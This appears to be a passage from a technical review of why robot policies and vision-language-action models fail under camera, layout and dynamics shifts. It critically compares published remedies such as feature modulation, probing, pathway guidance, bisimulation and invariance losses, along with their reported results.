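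As the inputs became less familiar, this reward-predicting network abstained more often, while a standard classifier almost never did. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the reward predictor outperformed the classifier by more as the shift grew. A robot could use the same method only if it had a safe action to fall back on, and stopping isn't always safe.

Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into a sequence of actions, responds differently to unfamiliar input. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They scored each output by its similarity to the recorded sequences, with 1 for an exact repeat and 0.5 for a path halfway between the two nearest recordings.

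The scores stayed close to 1 even when a picture of a cat or a dog replaced the scene camera's image. With unfamiliar images, the policy mostly repeated one or two of the 30 sequences. In two of seven altered scenes, it repeated the wrong one.

If the policy had ignored its input, we would expect its choices to be spread over all 30 sequences. The repeated choices fit better with unfamiliar features landing close to those of a particular training image. In the tests with animal pictures, the policy still had the wrist image and the arm's position, so it had not lost all information about the cup. He and colleagues propose that the policy works as a lookup table in general, but caution that policies trained on much more data may generalise instead of repeating.

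### Loss of feature diversity during RL training

In RL, training can reduce the variety of a network's features, so the network can represent distinct situations similarly even when the input is familiar. Researchers track this loss of variety with two measures.

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) defines feature rank as the smallest number of directions that together account for 99% of the features' total squared size. If four directions account for 90%, 9.5%, 0.4% and 0.1%, the rank is 2. With a rank of 1, all features lie close to a single line, so a linear action head can produce only actions along a line. A robot arm, for example, could not move sideways without also changing its grip in proportion.

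The other measure counts inactive units. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) divide a unit's average activation by the average for its layer and call the unit dormant if this score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a unit that averages 0.1 in a layer that averages 2 has a score of 0.05 and is dormant.

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN agents learned Atari games. The main cause appears to be that the training targets keep changing, because they depend on the agent's own estimates of future reward. In an image classifier, dormancy fell during training with fixed labels and rose when the researchers kept shuffling them. Dormancy also rose in RL on a fixed dataset, but fell when the targets were fixed too. Behaviour cloning has fixed targets, so this problem should affect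 it less.

ReDo, a remedy for dormant units, periodically gives them new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. It improved DQN's overall score on 17 Atari games.

Moalla and colleagues found that the policy network's feature rank declined during PPO training in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight simulated robot settings (four tasks, each with two types of unit). In some runs the rank collapsed, and the policy's performance collapsed with it. All units in the last hidden layer were then inactive, so the output depended only on the bias, and the policy chose actions with the same nearly uniform probabilities in every state. This resembles the reversion to a constant on unfamiliar inputs, but it happened on the agent's own training states.

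PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, but this limit fails when the network's features have low rank. If the features of two states point in the same direction, an update for one state also changes the action probabilities in the other, and the limit doesn't prevent that change. Penalizing changes in the features prevented the collapse in two Atari games, Phoenix and NameThisGame.

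### Which measures predict failure?

Dormancy is a poor warning sign. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained soft actor-critic agents on simulated robots and recorded when the critic's estimates of future reward grew out of control (diverged). In HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet no run diverged and the agents kept improving.

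In two other tasks, some runs diverged and others didn't. The table shows how well three measurements at step 15,000 predicted divergence by step 80,000. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the critic's estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in feature rank after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fall in rank predicted divergence about as well as the growth of the estimates did, so these results are stronger evidence against dormancy than against rank. Dormancy may still lower returns, because periodically resetting the HalfCheetah critic led to higher returns in all six paired runs. The critics were deliberately made very wide and without normalisation, and such critics diverge more often than standard ones.

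A higher rank isn't always better. In nine Pong runs in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the four with the lowest effective dimensionality reached expert level and the other five did not. Rank also doesn't always fall. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rank of a standard DQN agent's features rose from about 107 to 119 out of 128 on a simplified version of Breakout.

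*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that dormancy also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A unit that is inactive on every training state may respond to an unfamiliar one, so a count of dormant units from training doesn't establish how the network will behave after a shift.

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier for 2,500 epochs and altered the data during the first 1,000, for example by giving many images wrong labels. Its final accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but its accuracy on new images was significantly lower, even after 1,500 epochs on unaltered data.

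In a further experiment, the networks trained first on altered data and then on correct data. When the first-stage features were almost useless, supporting only about 30% accuracy on the real task, the final network did nearly as well as one trained on correct data throughout. Features that supported about 60% accuracy did more lasting damage. Igl and colleagues conclude that a network tends to keep old features that are good enough to reuse, even if they generalise poorly. Inactive units don't explain the damage well, partly because the affected networks used more directions in feature space, not fewer.

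Their remedy, ITER, periodically trains a new network to copy the current policy's outputs and then continues RL with the new network. This discards the old features but keeps the behaviour. Across six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER raised PPO's average score on new levels. In Climber, it improved performance on new levels without improving it on the training levels.

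## Is the fault in what the policy perceives or in how it acts?

When moving the camera or the cup makes the arm miss, the encoder may no longer capture where the cup is, or it may capture the position in a form the action head can't interpret. The head may also receive a usable position and still send the arm to the wrong place. The remedy depends on which of these happened, and two papers on VLAs disagree about the cause. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to the visual features, while *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the action head.

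### Correcting the visual features

Li and colleagues worked mainly with π0.5. Because a moved camera leaves the required motion unchanged, they argue that everything after the visual encoder should still work if it receives the right features. To test this, they froze the whole policy and added a correction to the encoder's output, which they call Feature Token Modulation (FTM):

F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

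F contains 2,048 features for each patch of the image. γ and β each contain one number per feature, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. Training on demonstrations from the new viewpoint determines these 4,096 numbers, and the same correction then applies to every patch of every image.

Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and moving the camera changes both to 0.5. With γ = 1 and β = 1, the correction doubles the feature and adds 1. The mean becomes 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 and the standard deviation becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as in training.

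Restoring a feature's mean and spread doesn't guarantee that its values are right. Suppose the feature used to be 3 for a cup on the left and 1 for a cup on the right, and is now 0 and 1. Its mean and spread have changed exactly as above, but the same correction gives 1 for the left and 3 for the right, swapping the two sides. Setting γ = −3 and β = 3 restores the original values. Training can find these settings because it compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's.

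Their other method, Feature Linear Adaptation (FLA), changes the encoder itself. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA. Training adjusts the thin matrices B and A while W stays fixed. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but at the rank of 16 used here, B and A together have only 32,000.

The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO tasks. The last row is a standard low-rank update (LoRA) applied across the policy.

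| Adaptation of π0.5 | Trained parameters | New viewpoints | Lighting | Texture | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| FTM | about 4,000 | 87.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 90.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| LoRA | 467 million | 90.3 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.5 |

All three adaptations need one human demonstration per task in the new condition. Nearly all the benefit is for new viewpoints, because the other changes barely affected π0.5 even without adaptation. FTM falls furthest behind on the long tasks, with 70.0% against 77.5% for FLA.

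Where a correction is applied matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues also trained extra input tokens, with about 131,000 parameters. They describe the result as a modest improvement, but the adapted policy averaged 75.1% across the four kinds of change, below the unadapted policy's 83.6%.

FTM can only rescale and shift the encoder's output, so it couldn't restore task information that the encoder had lost. The large gain therefore suggests that the output still contained this information after the camera moved, but in a form the rest of the policy couldn't use.

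Two other explanations are possible. The first is that the policy relies on the wrist camera, whose image still looks as it did in training because the tests move only the scene camera. Training could have led to this by reducing the influence of misleading features, since setting γ to −1 and β to 0 removes a feature altogether. The second is that the policy recognises the task and repeats a familiar motion without locating anything, which may be enough because the objects stay close to their training positions. Moving the cup as well as the camera, with the wrist image masked, would test both explanations.

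### Drift in theory and on a real robot

The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* links feature drift to lost performance. It assumes that a change in the features changes the policy's action probabilities by at most L times as much. The average change in those probabilities then satisfies:

average change ≤ L · E[‖z − z*‖]

Here z is the feature vector from the new viewpoint and z* is the average feature vector in training. With L = 0.1 and an average distance of 2 between them, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most 0.2 on average. If a correction like FTM brings the features within ε of z*, the bound becomes Lε. Under a third theorem, the error left by the best low-rank update depends on the part of the ideal update that the low-rank update omits.

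These theorems can't locate the fault, because one of their assumptions is that performance falls solely because of drift in the visual features. The choice of z* is also a problem, because with γ = −1 and β = z*, FTM would replace every image's features with the same average. The bound would then be zero, even though the policy could no longer tell images apart. A more useful bound would compare each new image with one of the same scene from the training camera.

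A two-dimensional plot of the features fits the drift account better. Features from the new viewpoint form a separate cluster before adaptation and lie next to those from the original viewpoint afterwards. Such plots distort distances between clusters, so they are weak evidence of how far the features moved.

Li and colleagues also adapted π0.5 on a real Franka arm, using FLA and a single demonstration from a new viewpoint. The five tasks were picking up a block, stacking it on another, opening a drawer, pressing a button and closing a microwave door. They report consistent success on all five but give no success rates.

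### Repairing the action side instead

Even a large gain from correcting the features doesn't prove that the fault began there. Suppose an action head multiplies a feature z by 3, and a camera move changes the feature to z′, where z = 2z′ + 1. An engineer can restore the original action either by sending 2z′ + 1 to the old head or by keeping z′ and changing the head to compute 6z′ + 3. Both repaired policies produce the same action for every image, so we can't tell from their success which part was at fault.

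Kim, Kim and Gong (2026) made this comparison in *VLA-ZO*, using π0.5 with moved cameras. They trained a low-rank update either in the vision encoder, as in FLA, or in the part that generates actions, freezing everything before that part. They trained it by making random changes to the parameters and comparing the resulting errors, which saves memory but gives only a rough estimate of the best update.

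Average success rose from 48.3% without adaptation to 56.6% with the encoder update and 58.2% with the action-side update. The action-side update was better for medium camera shifts and slightly worse for large ones. Its average advantage of 1.6 points is too small to show that the fault is in how the policy acts, but its gain over no adaptation is evidence that non-visual changes can also help. OpenVLA-OFT gained little from either update, rising from 49.5% to 51.0% with the encoder update and 52.7% with the action-side update.

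Both repairs were far less successful here than in Li and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues used five demonstrations for all 40 tasks, instead of one for each task, and the rougher training method. With better training, one repair might outperform the other.

A single correction also has limits. *WARP-VLA* (2026) adapted policies to moved wrist cameras and found that one shared correction helped, but less than a set of corrections for different views. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) reports that all methods using a single demonstration get worse under large viewpoint shifts. FLA still reached 87.9% under large shifts, but it had a demonstration of every task it was tested on.

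### What a probe finds in a failing policy

*ProbeAct* examines the failures of OpenVLA-OFT on *LIBERO-Plus*. The researchers trained a probe to predict the 3D positions of the relevant objects from the image features at layer 8 of the language model, using 50,000 recorded frames and the true positions from the simulator. On held-out frames, the probe explained 96.8% of the variation in position. Probes on later layers explained slightly less, down to 93.4% at layer 28.

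The researchers then ran 300 episodes with changed object layouts. They measured how far the probe's prediction was from the target object, and how far the gripper was from the object when it first closed. The table gives the average errors in centimetres.

| Episodes | Probe | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Failed | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| All | 6.9 | 23.6 |

*ProbeAct* gives the probe's error on failed episodes as 12.4 cm in its text but 10.4 cm in its table. The averages over all episodes fit 10.4 cm better, though not exactly. With either figure, the features contain a much better estimate of the object's position than the arm's movement suggests. *ProbeAct* concludes that perception stays intact and that the failure lies only in the action head.

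That claim is too strong, because the position information was also worse in failed episodes, where the probe's error is three times its error in successful ones. An arm that reached exactly to the position the probe predicted would often miss a cup by more than the cup's width. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained directly on object positions and reads them from a single frame, while the gripper's position includes errors compounded over many actions.

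*From Intention to Execution* (2025) scored whether a policy intended the right action separately from whether it completed the task, and found a similar gap. Most VLAs built on vision-language models intended the right action in 80–100% of cases, but their success rates were far lower. However, choosing the right object is easier than locating it to within a centimetre, so this gap doesn't rule out imprecise perception.

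ProbeAct also uses the probe to recover from failures. A grasp counts as failed if the gripper closes completely or rises while the object stays on the table. The software then moves the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the policy fails again in the same place, the software sets up a spherical no-go zone around that point and changes the policy's movements just enough to keep the arm out of it.

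Overall success on *LIBERO-Plus* rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gains were for changed starting postures, from 31.9% to 40.3%, and moved cameras, from 56.4% to 63.8%. In the goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed 151 of the 875 tasks it had failed without the intervention. The reported totals leave 73 tasks unaccounted for, presumably ones it completed only without the intervention.

The recovery method is weak evidence about the action head. It pushes the arm away from places where a grasp failed, rather than towards the position the probe predicts, so some of the gain may come from trying again. All the tests were in simulation.

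### Information the policy doesn't use

A probe can read information that has no effect on the policy's actions. The cup's position might be present in directions that the later layers barely respond to, much like the nullspace features in the previous section. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read task-relevant information in every VLA tested. Yet changing the object's name in π0.5's instruction had no detectable effect on where the arm ended up. In the object suite, the name accounted for less than 6% of the variation in final position over 220 runs.

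To find out what a policy uses, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure the effect on its behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, did this with π0.5 on the position test from *LIBERO-PRO*, which swaps the requested object with another. The arm usually went to where the requested object had been.

The instruction can affect π0.5's actions through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, the parts of the network that process the image take in the object's name, and the action generator then uses the result. In the direct pathway, the instruction reaches the action generator without passing through those image-processing parts. The researchers blocked one pathway at a time and counted the runs in which the gripper first closed on the requested object.

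| Blocked pathway | Object moved | Object in its training position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | – |
| Grounding | 0 of 200 | – |
| Direct | 64 of 200 | 199 of 200 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated correct reaches, so π0.5 does use the image to locate the named object. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled correct reaches, so that pathway tends to take a shortcut, sending the arm to where the object was in training. The direct pathway is almost unnecessary in familiar scenes, where both pathways send the arm to the same place.

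Pathway-Separated Guidance is a method based on this finding. Each time π0.5 refines an action, the method removes the direct pathway's effect and adds five times the grounding pathway's effect. On the object suite with moved targets, the share of correct reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

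These results support part of *ProbeAct*'s claim, since π0.5 can have usable information about the target and still reach elsewhere. But the error comes from how the instruction influences the action, not from an inability to make the right movement. With the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 still made no correct reach in 136 of 200 runs, so that pathway can't be the only problem.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also attributes the error to the choice of target. After choosing the wrong object, its policy could still use visual feedback to guide the arm to that object when it was moved.

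### Recombining tasks with text latents

A policy may also fail at a task even when it has learned every movement the task requires. For example, π0 can put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on a cabinet, but it usually fails to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0 using Text Latent* (Quanyi Li, 2025) tested whether changing π0's hidden states could make it combine such skills.

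A text latent is the average of the hidden states at the positions of the instruction's words, taken over 20 demonstrations of one task. It can partly replace the instruction. With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded in 16–28% of runs, depending on the suite, and adding the task's text latent raised this to 81–94%.

To combine two tasks, Li added the difference between their latents, T₁ and T₂, to the hidden states h. The published formula simplifies to:

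h′ = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

The mixing value α rises from 0 to 1 during the run. At the start, the change strengthens the first task and suppresses the second. It has no effect halfway through, and by the end it strengthens the second task and suppresses the first. On 20 recombined tasks with ten runs each, π0's success rate rose from 9% to 83%.

The policy therefore already had most of the movements it needed. But the method may not need hidden states, since just switching from one task's instruction to the other's halfway through raised success to 69%. Both methods also need a person to pick two suitable tasks and time the change, which is much of what π0 failed to do by itself.

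The method also doesn't improve π0's ability to locate objects. In one test, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had been in training and moved the bottle elsewhere within reach. Given the latent and instruction for picking up the wine bottle, π0 picked up the orange juice. In a separate test with the targets in new places, π0 and three other VLAs failed every run. The 83% therefore shows only that π0 can recombine movements to familiar places.

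### Steering a navigation model

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) changed the hidden states of AwareVLN, a model that follows spoken-style directions through buildings. AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing an action. It did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but only 3% with a lower fisheye camera in the same simulated situations.

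The researchers averaged the hidden states from cases where the model reasoned and from cases where it acted directly. They then added the difference between the two averages, d, to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αd

With α = 0.5, the model reasoned in 20% of decisions, more often than with its usual camera, and with α = 4 it reasoned in every decision. Random vectors left the rate at 3% or below, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size.

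On a real robot, AwareVLN completed 37.2% of trials by itself. Whenever an operator judged that it had failed, the researchers switched on steering and let it continue, which raised the total to 74.4%. These percentages match 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials. The gain can't all be credited to steering, because the model also got another chance and an operator decided when it needed one. A fair comparison would give the unsteered model the same second chance.

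The steering experiment is a useful counterpart to FTM because it shows that a repair can work far from where the problem starts. The failure starts with a change of camera, but modifying a later layer restores the missing behaviour.

### Different models and different shifts

Li and colleagues and *ProbeAct* disagree partly because they studied different shifts. When the camera moves, the old motion still works once the policy recognises the situation, which favours repairing the features. *ProbeAct* compared the probe with the gripper under changed object layouts, where the camera stays put and the features keep their familiar form. The arm may need a new motion for a new layout, so failures after the encoder are more likely. The same policy could fail in both ways.

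Results also differ between policies. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested six VLAs by leaving the scene unchanged and naming a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT (which *ProbeAct* studied), TurboVLA and SmolVLA kept going to the original object's location. The new instruction redirected π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, but to where the newly named object had been in training. The π0.5 result conflicts with *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which found that the object's name had no detectable effect on that model. The effect may depend on the scenes or on how each team fine-tuned the model.

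Even closely related models can fail for different reasons. The three π models start from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. Only π0.5 kept this property after training on robot data. π0 and π0-FAST had lost it before fine-tuning on LIBERO began. A model may not use what it attends to, but the blocking experiments also suggest that π0 and π0.5 differ in this way. π0 still did not go to a moved object when either pathway was blocked, whereas blocking the direct pathway helped π0.5. π0 therefore seems to need better visual grounding, while π0.5 also needs its existing grounding to have more influence.

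The distance the target moved also matters. When it was more than 30 cm, Pathway-Separated Guidance brought π0.5 to the target in 50% of runs. Replacing the model's own grounding signal with the true direction to the target raised this to 81%. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from a grounding signal that was too weak or inaccurate, rather than from the arm being unable to reach the target.

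The cause can vary between objects on the same table. For alphabet soup and butter, π0.5's attention identified the moved object, and strengthening the grounding pathway improved its reaches. For barbecue sauce, its attention barely favored the correct object, and neither strengthening the grounding pathway nor suppressing the direct pathway helped.

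## Can training teach a representation to ignore irrelevant changes?

FTM repaired π0.5's features after the camera had moved, using demonstrations from the new viewpoint. A policy that needed no repair would have to compute usable features for views it had never met. Many methods aim for this by adding a term to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

The task loss is the usual one for cloning or RL, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty encourages invariance, meaning that the policy's features or actions stay the same when something irrelevant to the task changes. Identical features for every image would satisfy the penalty, so another part of the loss has to preserve useful information. The methods differ mainly in how they get information about which changes are irrelevant.

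### Altered images and matched views

In the oldest approach, an engineer decides which changes are irrelevant. The training images are then shifted, cropped or recoloured, while the correct output stays the same. RAD (2020) trained RL agents on images altered this way. DrQ, from the same year, averaged the critic's estimates over several slightly shifted copies of each image. SVEA (2021) computed the training targets from unaltered images only, because strong alterations had made the targets noisy and training unstable.

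These edits help only if they leave the correct action unchanged. Mirroring an image moves a cup from left to right, so the robot must reach in a different direction, and recolouring an image removes the cue a robot needs to sort red blocks from blue ones. Editing an image also imitates camera movement poorly, because when a camera moves, near objects shift more than far ones and hidden surfaces come into view.

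*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* avoids this problem by using two real views of the same moment. The researchers reset a simulator to recorded states from LIBERO and rendered each one from the normal camera and from a moved one, which gave 338,575 pairs. They then fine-tuned π0.5, which generates actions by starting from random noise and following a predicted velocity towards a chunk of actions. If v₀ and v₁ are the velocities predicted from the normal and the moved camera, and u is the correct velocity, the loss is:

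½ (‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

The last term increases the penalty for errors that depend on the camera, even though both views already have the same target. Suppose the target u is 0. The first part of the loss is 1 whether the two views give +1 and −1 or both give +1. The last term adds 4λ in the first case and nothing in the second. With the settings used, disagreement between the views counted about 2.8 times as much as it would have without the term.

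The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO and on the camera changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, with the wrist camera masked throughout.

| Training data and loss | Normal camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Normal camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Public data with moved cameras | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Matched pairs, no consistency term | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Matched pairs, consistency term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Consistency term on wrongly matched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

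Most of the improvement comes from the extra views, which raise success with a moved camera by 63 points before the consistency term adds another 7.4. The term depends heavily on correct pairs, as the last row shows, because forcing the same velocity on two different situations pulls every prediction towards an average. Too much weight on the term also does harm. In earlier runs with a simpler set-up, raising the weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered success with moved cameras from 80.9% to 68.1%.

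The cameras in these training pairs came from the same range as the test cameras. When the researchers left out parts of the range, the term still helped at horizontal angles, distances and camera rotations beyond those in training. But after training on pairs with a camera raised by 8°, the policies with the term did worse at an elevation of 15° than the policies without it, in both training runs. In this restricted setting, the term also lowered success with the normal camera.

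Three synchronised cameras filmed 70 demonstrations of each of three tasks on a real robot arm. From three new camera positions, the policy succeeded in 67 of 90 runs with the consistency term and 48 of 90 without it. From the training positions, the term made almost no difference, with 79 successes with it and 80 without. Taking headphones off a stand remained difficult from the new positions because some views hid the thin headband. The policy succeeded at this task in 14 of 30 runs with the term and 5 of 30 without it.

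The term acts on the predicted actions and does not constrain the features. The researchers had first tried changing the features. They gave π0.5 additional features that stay stable across viewpoints, but success with moved cameras was only 15.3%. Shuffled or constant features did about as well, so the policy was apparently not using them. They also tried forcing the visual information through a narrow layer, which gave 67.4% success, against 71.4% for ordinary training on the same data. These trials were exploratory, and the researchers don't regard them as ruling out feature-level methods.

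Matched pairs require synchronised cameras or a simulator that can return to an exact state. Most robot datasets were recorded with a single camera, so they can't supply such pairs.

### States that lead to the same rewards

Bisimulation replaces the engineer's list of edits with the reward. Two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again equivalent. Exact equivalence is rare, so learning methods use a distance:

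d(s, s′) = |r − r′| + γ · W(P, P′)

Here r and r′ are the rewards in the two states, and P and P′ are the distributions of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into P′. The definition is recursive because W is computed using d itself. The strict version takes the largest value over all actions, while practical versions use the actions the policy takes.

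If two states differ only in the wallpaper, the same action earns the same reward in both, so |r − r′| is 0, and the next states also differ only in the wallpaper. If D is the largest distance between any two such states, the formula with γ = 0.9 gives D ≤ 0.9 · D, which is possible only if D is 0. An ideal encoder therefore gives both states the same features, even if most of the pixels differ.

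Now suppose the cup is within reach in one state and locked behind glass in the other. The arm would earn a reward of 1 after three steps in the first and nothing in the second. The distance between the states is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so their features have to differ.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this distance into a training loss. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), draws pairs of recorded states and adjusts the encoder to minimise:

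(‖z − z′‖₁ − |r − r′| − γ · W(P̂, P̂′))²

z and z′ are the features of the two states, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between them, and P̂ and P̂′ are a learned model's predictions of the features that come next. If the rewards differ by 0.2 and the predictions are 0.5 apart, the features should be 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 apart. Training updates the policy, the encoder and the prediction model in turn, because a single combined loss was less stable.

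Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background, and on a highway simulator with changing clouds, weather and time of day. They report that DBC was substantially more robust to the background videos than methods that learn by contrasting images with one another or by reconstructing the image, which requires the network to retain the video.

States close together under this distance also provably have similar best achievable rewards, but they may require different actions. Suppose the cup is 20 cm to the left of the gripper in one state and 20 cm to the right in another. A good policy reaches left in the first and right in the second, but collects the same reward after the same number of steps in both, so the distance based on the policy's own actions is 0. DBC also trains the encoder with the critic's loss, which can keep such states apart.

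Sparse rewards weaken the method further. If the only reward comes when the cup leaves the table, every recorded reward is 0 until the policy first lifts a cup, and an encoder that outputs the same features for every image has a loss of 0. Even after some successes, with γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away contributes only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 to the distance. A γ closer to 1 reduces this problem.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise says that bisimulation features mainly capture what the reward depends on, and can miss things the robot needs for control if the reward is uninformative. It also says that DBC's loss doesn't guarantee the coarsest grouping of states, because the prediction model can make the features keep noise that is correlated over time. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases similarity on what the agent can control instead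 of on reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to a model that predicts future features, and plans with the result. Policies cloned from demonstrations without rewards, including most VLAs, can't use DBC's loss directly because it requires rewards.

### Putting a price on information

An information bottleneck treats every bit that the features keep about the input as a cost, and every bit that helps with a chosen target as a gain. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, used one for hidden changes in a robot's dynamics, such as a heavier body, which no single observation reveals. Their encoder compresses the last ten steps of states, actions and rewards, O, into a code Z, and the policy receives the code along with the current state. The loss is:

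β · I(Z; O) − I(C; Z)

Here C is the context (the hidden physical parameters), I is again mutual information in bits, and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the last ten steps contain 2 bits that identify which of four equally likely masses is present, plus 6 bits of noise. A code that keeps everything has a loss of 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2. A code that keeps only the mass has a loss of 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1, and an empty code has a loss of 0. The best code therefore keeps the mass and drops the noise.

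Neither quantity can be computed exactly for a large network, so training uses two approximations. It penalises codes that deviate from a standard bell-shaped distribution, and it uses a contrastive loss to pull together codes from the same context and push apart codes from different ones. β rises during training, so the policy learns first from detailed codes and later from more compressed ones.

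Gu and colleagues call a code control-sufficient if a policy that receives it can get as much reward as one that receives the context itself. In the strong version, the code must also give the correct future reward of every action in every context. Such a code doesn't always have to keep all the available information about the context, although Gu and colleagues state that it must. If the context includes the weight of a box that the robot never needs to touch, the weight changes how the world responds without changing the value of any action, so the code can omit it. The contrastive loss would still train the encoder to keep this information.

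The tests of BCPO used six simulated tasks. A scaling factor multiplied the masses and, in CartPole, also the length of the pole. It ranged from 0.75 to 2.0 in training and from 0.5 to 2.5 in testing. The table gives average returns over five training runs. The second row is for a policy that receives the same ten steps without compression, and the third is for a policy trained on varied physics with no information about the past.

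| Policy | CartPole | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPO | 365 | 1,234 | 1,652 | 3,129 | 1,965 | 2,106 |
| Ten steps, uncompressed | 419 | 1,477 | 1,742 | 2,178 | 102 | 698 |
| Varied physics only | 384 | 1,266 | 1,716 | 2,450 | 1,685 | 2,018 |

According to the paper's text, BCPO leads on five of the six tasks, but in its table BCPO ranks first among the eight methods on only three, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. On the simpler robots, using the uncompressed history worked better. Compression clearly helped on Ant and Humanoid, where the critic seems to have struggled with the longer input. On Humanoid, BCPO's lead over training with varied physics alone is only 4%, less than the spread between runs.

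These averages are also weaker evidence about unseen dynamics than they appear to be, because 62.5% of the test range lies inside the training range. A separate stress test covered values from 0.1 to 5.0. Returns fell gradually outside the training range on most tasks, while in CartPole the pole lost balance fastest when it was very light.

### Separating what changes from what stays

A policy doesn't have to discard the camera angle to be robust to it. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, divide the features into an invariant part and a variant part, so that the camera angle can go into the variant part. Their method builds on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns by predicting the features of other observations instead of their pixels. The loss has three parts:

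L = L_pred + λ₁ · E‖h − h′‖² + λ₂ · L_var

L_pred is the prediction error. h and h′ are the invariant parts of the features for two matched observations, which have the same task content but differ in some other way. L_var keeps the features from collapsing to a constant.

Prediction alone can't separate a cup's position, p, from the camera angle, c. The features (p, c) and the mixed features (p + c, p − c) contain the same information and can support equally good predictions. A matched pair of observations with the same p but different c distinguishes the two sets of features, because p stays the same while p + c changes.

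The matched pairs have to vary the irrelevant factors in every direction. If the light always dims by one percent for each degree that the camera turns, the percentage of dimming minus the degrees of turning stays constant, and training can store that combination in the invariant part. Hua and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct split if no such combination stays constant, the hidden factors follow a simple Gaussian process, and the sizes of the two parts are known. In a synthetic test, the invariant part explained 99.8% of the variation in the true invariant factors, compared with 96.1% without matched pairs and 71.3% with shuffled pairs.

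They also used behavior cloning to train policies for two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and picking one up, from 800 demonstrations each. They then tested the policies with the camera turned by 10°, the lights dimmed to 60%, or both. A run counted as a success if the cube came within 10 cm of its goal at any time. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task and input to the policy | No change | Camera | Light | Both |
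|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, raw images | 98.0 | 12.8 | 98.3 | 12.7 |
| Push, invariant part | 99.3 | 71.5 | 99.7 | 64.5 |
| Push, both parts | 99.3 | 75.3 | 98.3 | 70.2 |
| Pick, raw images | 14.0 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Pick, invariant part | 45.0 | 30.3 | 42.7 | 28.3 |
| Pick, both parts | 46.3 | 27.7 | 43.3 | 30.3 |

SplitJEPA's gain when the camera moves is large, even against the best other method, a frozen pretrained encoder that reached 48.0% on the pushing task. Some of that gain may come from the side-camera images that the SplitJEPA encoder also trained on. The picking results are weak even when nothing is changed. Several baselines scored exactly 10.0% in every training run, which suggests that the cube started within 10 cm of its goal in about ten of the 100 test episodes. If so, all the picking scores are about ten points too high.

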